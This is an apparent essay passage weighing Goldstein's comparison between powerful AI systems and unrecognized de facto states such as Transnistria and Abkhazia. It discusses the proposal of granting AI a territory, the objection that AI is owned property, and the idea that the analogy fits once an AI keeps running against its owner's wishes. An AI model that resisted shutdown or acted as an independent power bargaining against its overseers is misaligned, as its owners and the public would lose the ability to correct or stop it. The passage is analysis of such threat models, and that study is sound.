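One reader of Goldstein's online summary, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, objected that an AI catastrophe might be less like a rival than a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. This is a reasonable doubt about an AI far more powerful than people, but it is less convincing for the systems Goldstein describes, which could predict what people would do and adjust their own plans.

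To make up for the missing markers, Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that disputes could center on its border. A border might well make a conflict easier to limit, but the history of de facto states is a reason for caution. Every de facto state has a place that no one else's police can enter. An AI lacks such a place, and a territory would give it one.

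### Is an AI the wrong kind of thing to compare?

A critic could reject the whole comparison because an AI is a product with an owner, not a political community. Transnistria has several hundred thousand people, with families and opinions about who should govern them, and nobody owns them. A company that deletes a model is disposing of its property, not conquering anyone. Words like "client" and "surrender" could make a software failure sound like a rebellion. They could also help the company avoid blame if the public came to see the AI as an independent power and forgot who built it and chose to release it. Mohseni makes the related point that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and the important question is how those people treat everyone else.

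The comparison concerns the conditions of survival, not status. One can ask who supplies an AI's electricity, and whether the supplier could cut it off, without deciding whether the AI has rights or a mind. Goldstein argues that his analysis would apply to a single powerful system, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, because the kind of agent matters less than the structure of the game. Some of the human cases were not political communities either. The PCC is a criminal organization, and Manchukuo was in many ways a product of the Kwantung Army. The Lytton Commission could establish who controlled Manchukuo without treating it as a nation.

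While an AI's owner is able and willing to switch it off, the owner is the one to study, and the law on dangerous products is a better guide than the history of de facto states such as Abkhazia. The comparison with those states becomes useful when an AI keeps running against its owner's wishes, or when the owner no longer dares to stop it. Even then, not every finding about them applies to an AI. Kolstø attributed the survival of unrecognized states partly to a shared national identity, and there is no good reason to expect anything like that in an AI.
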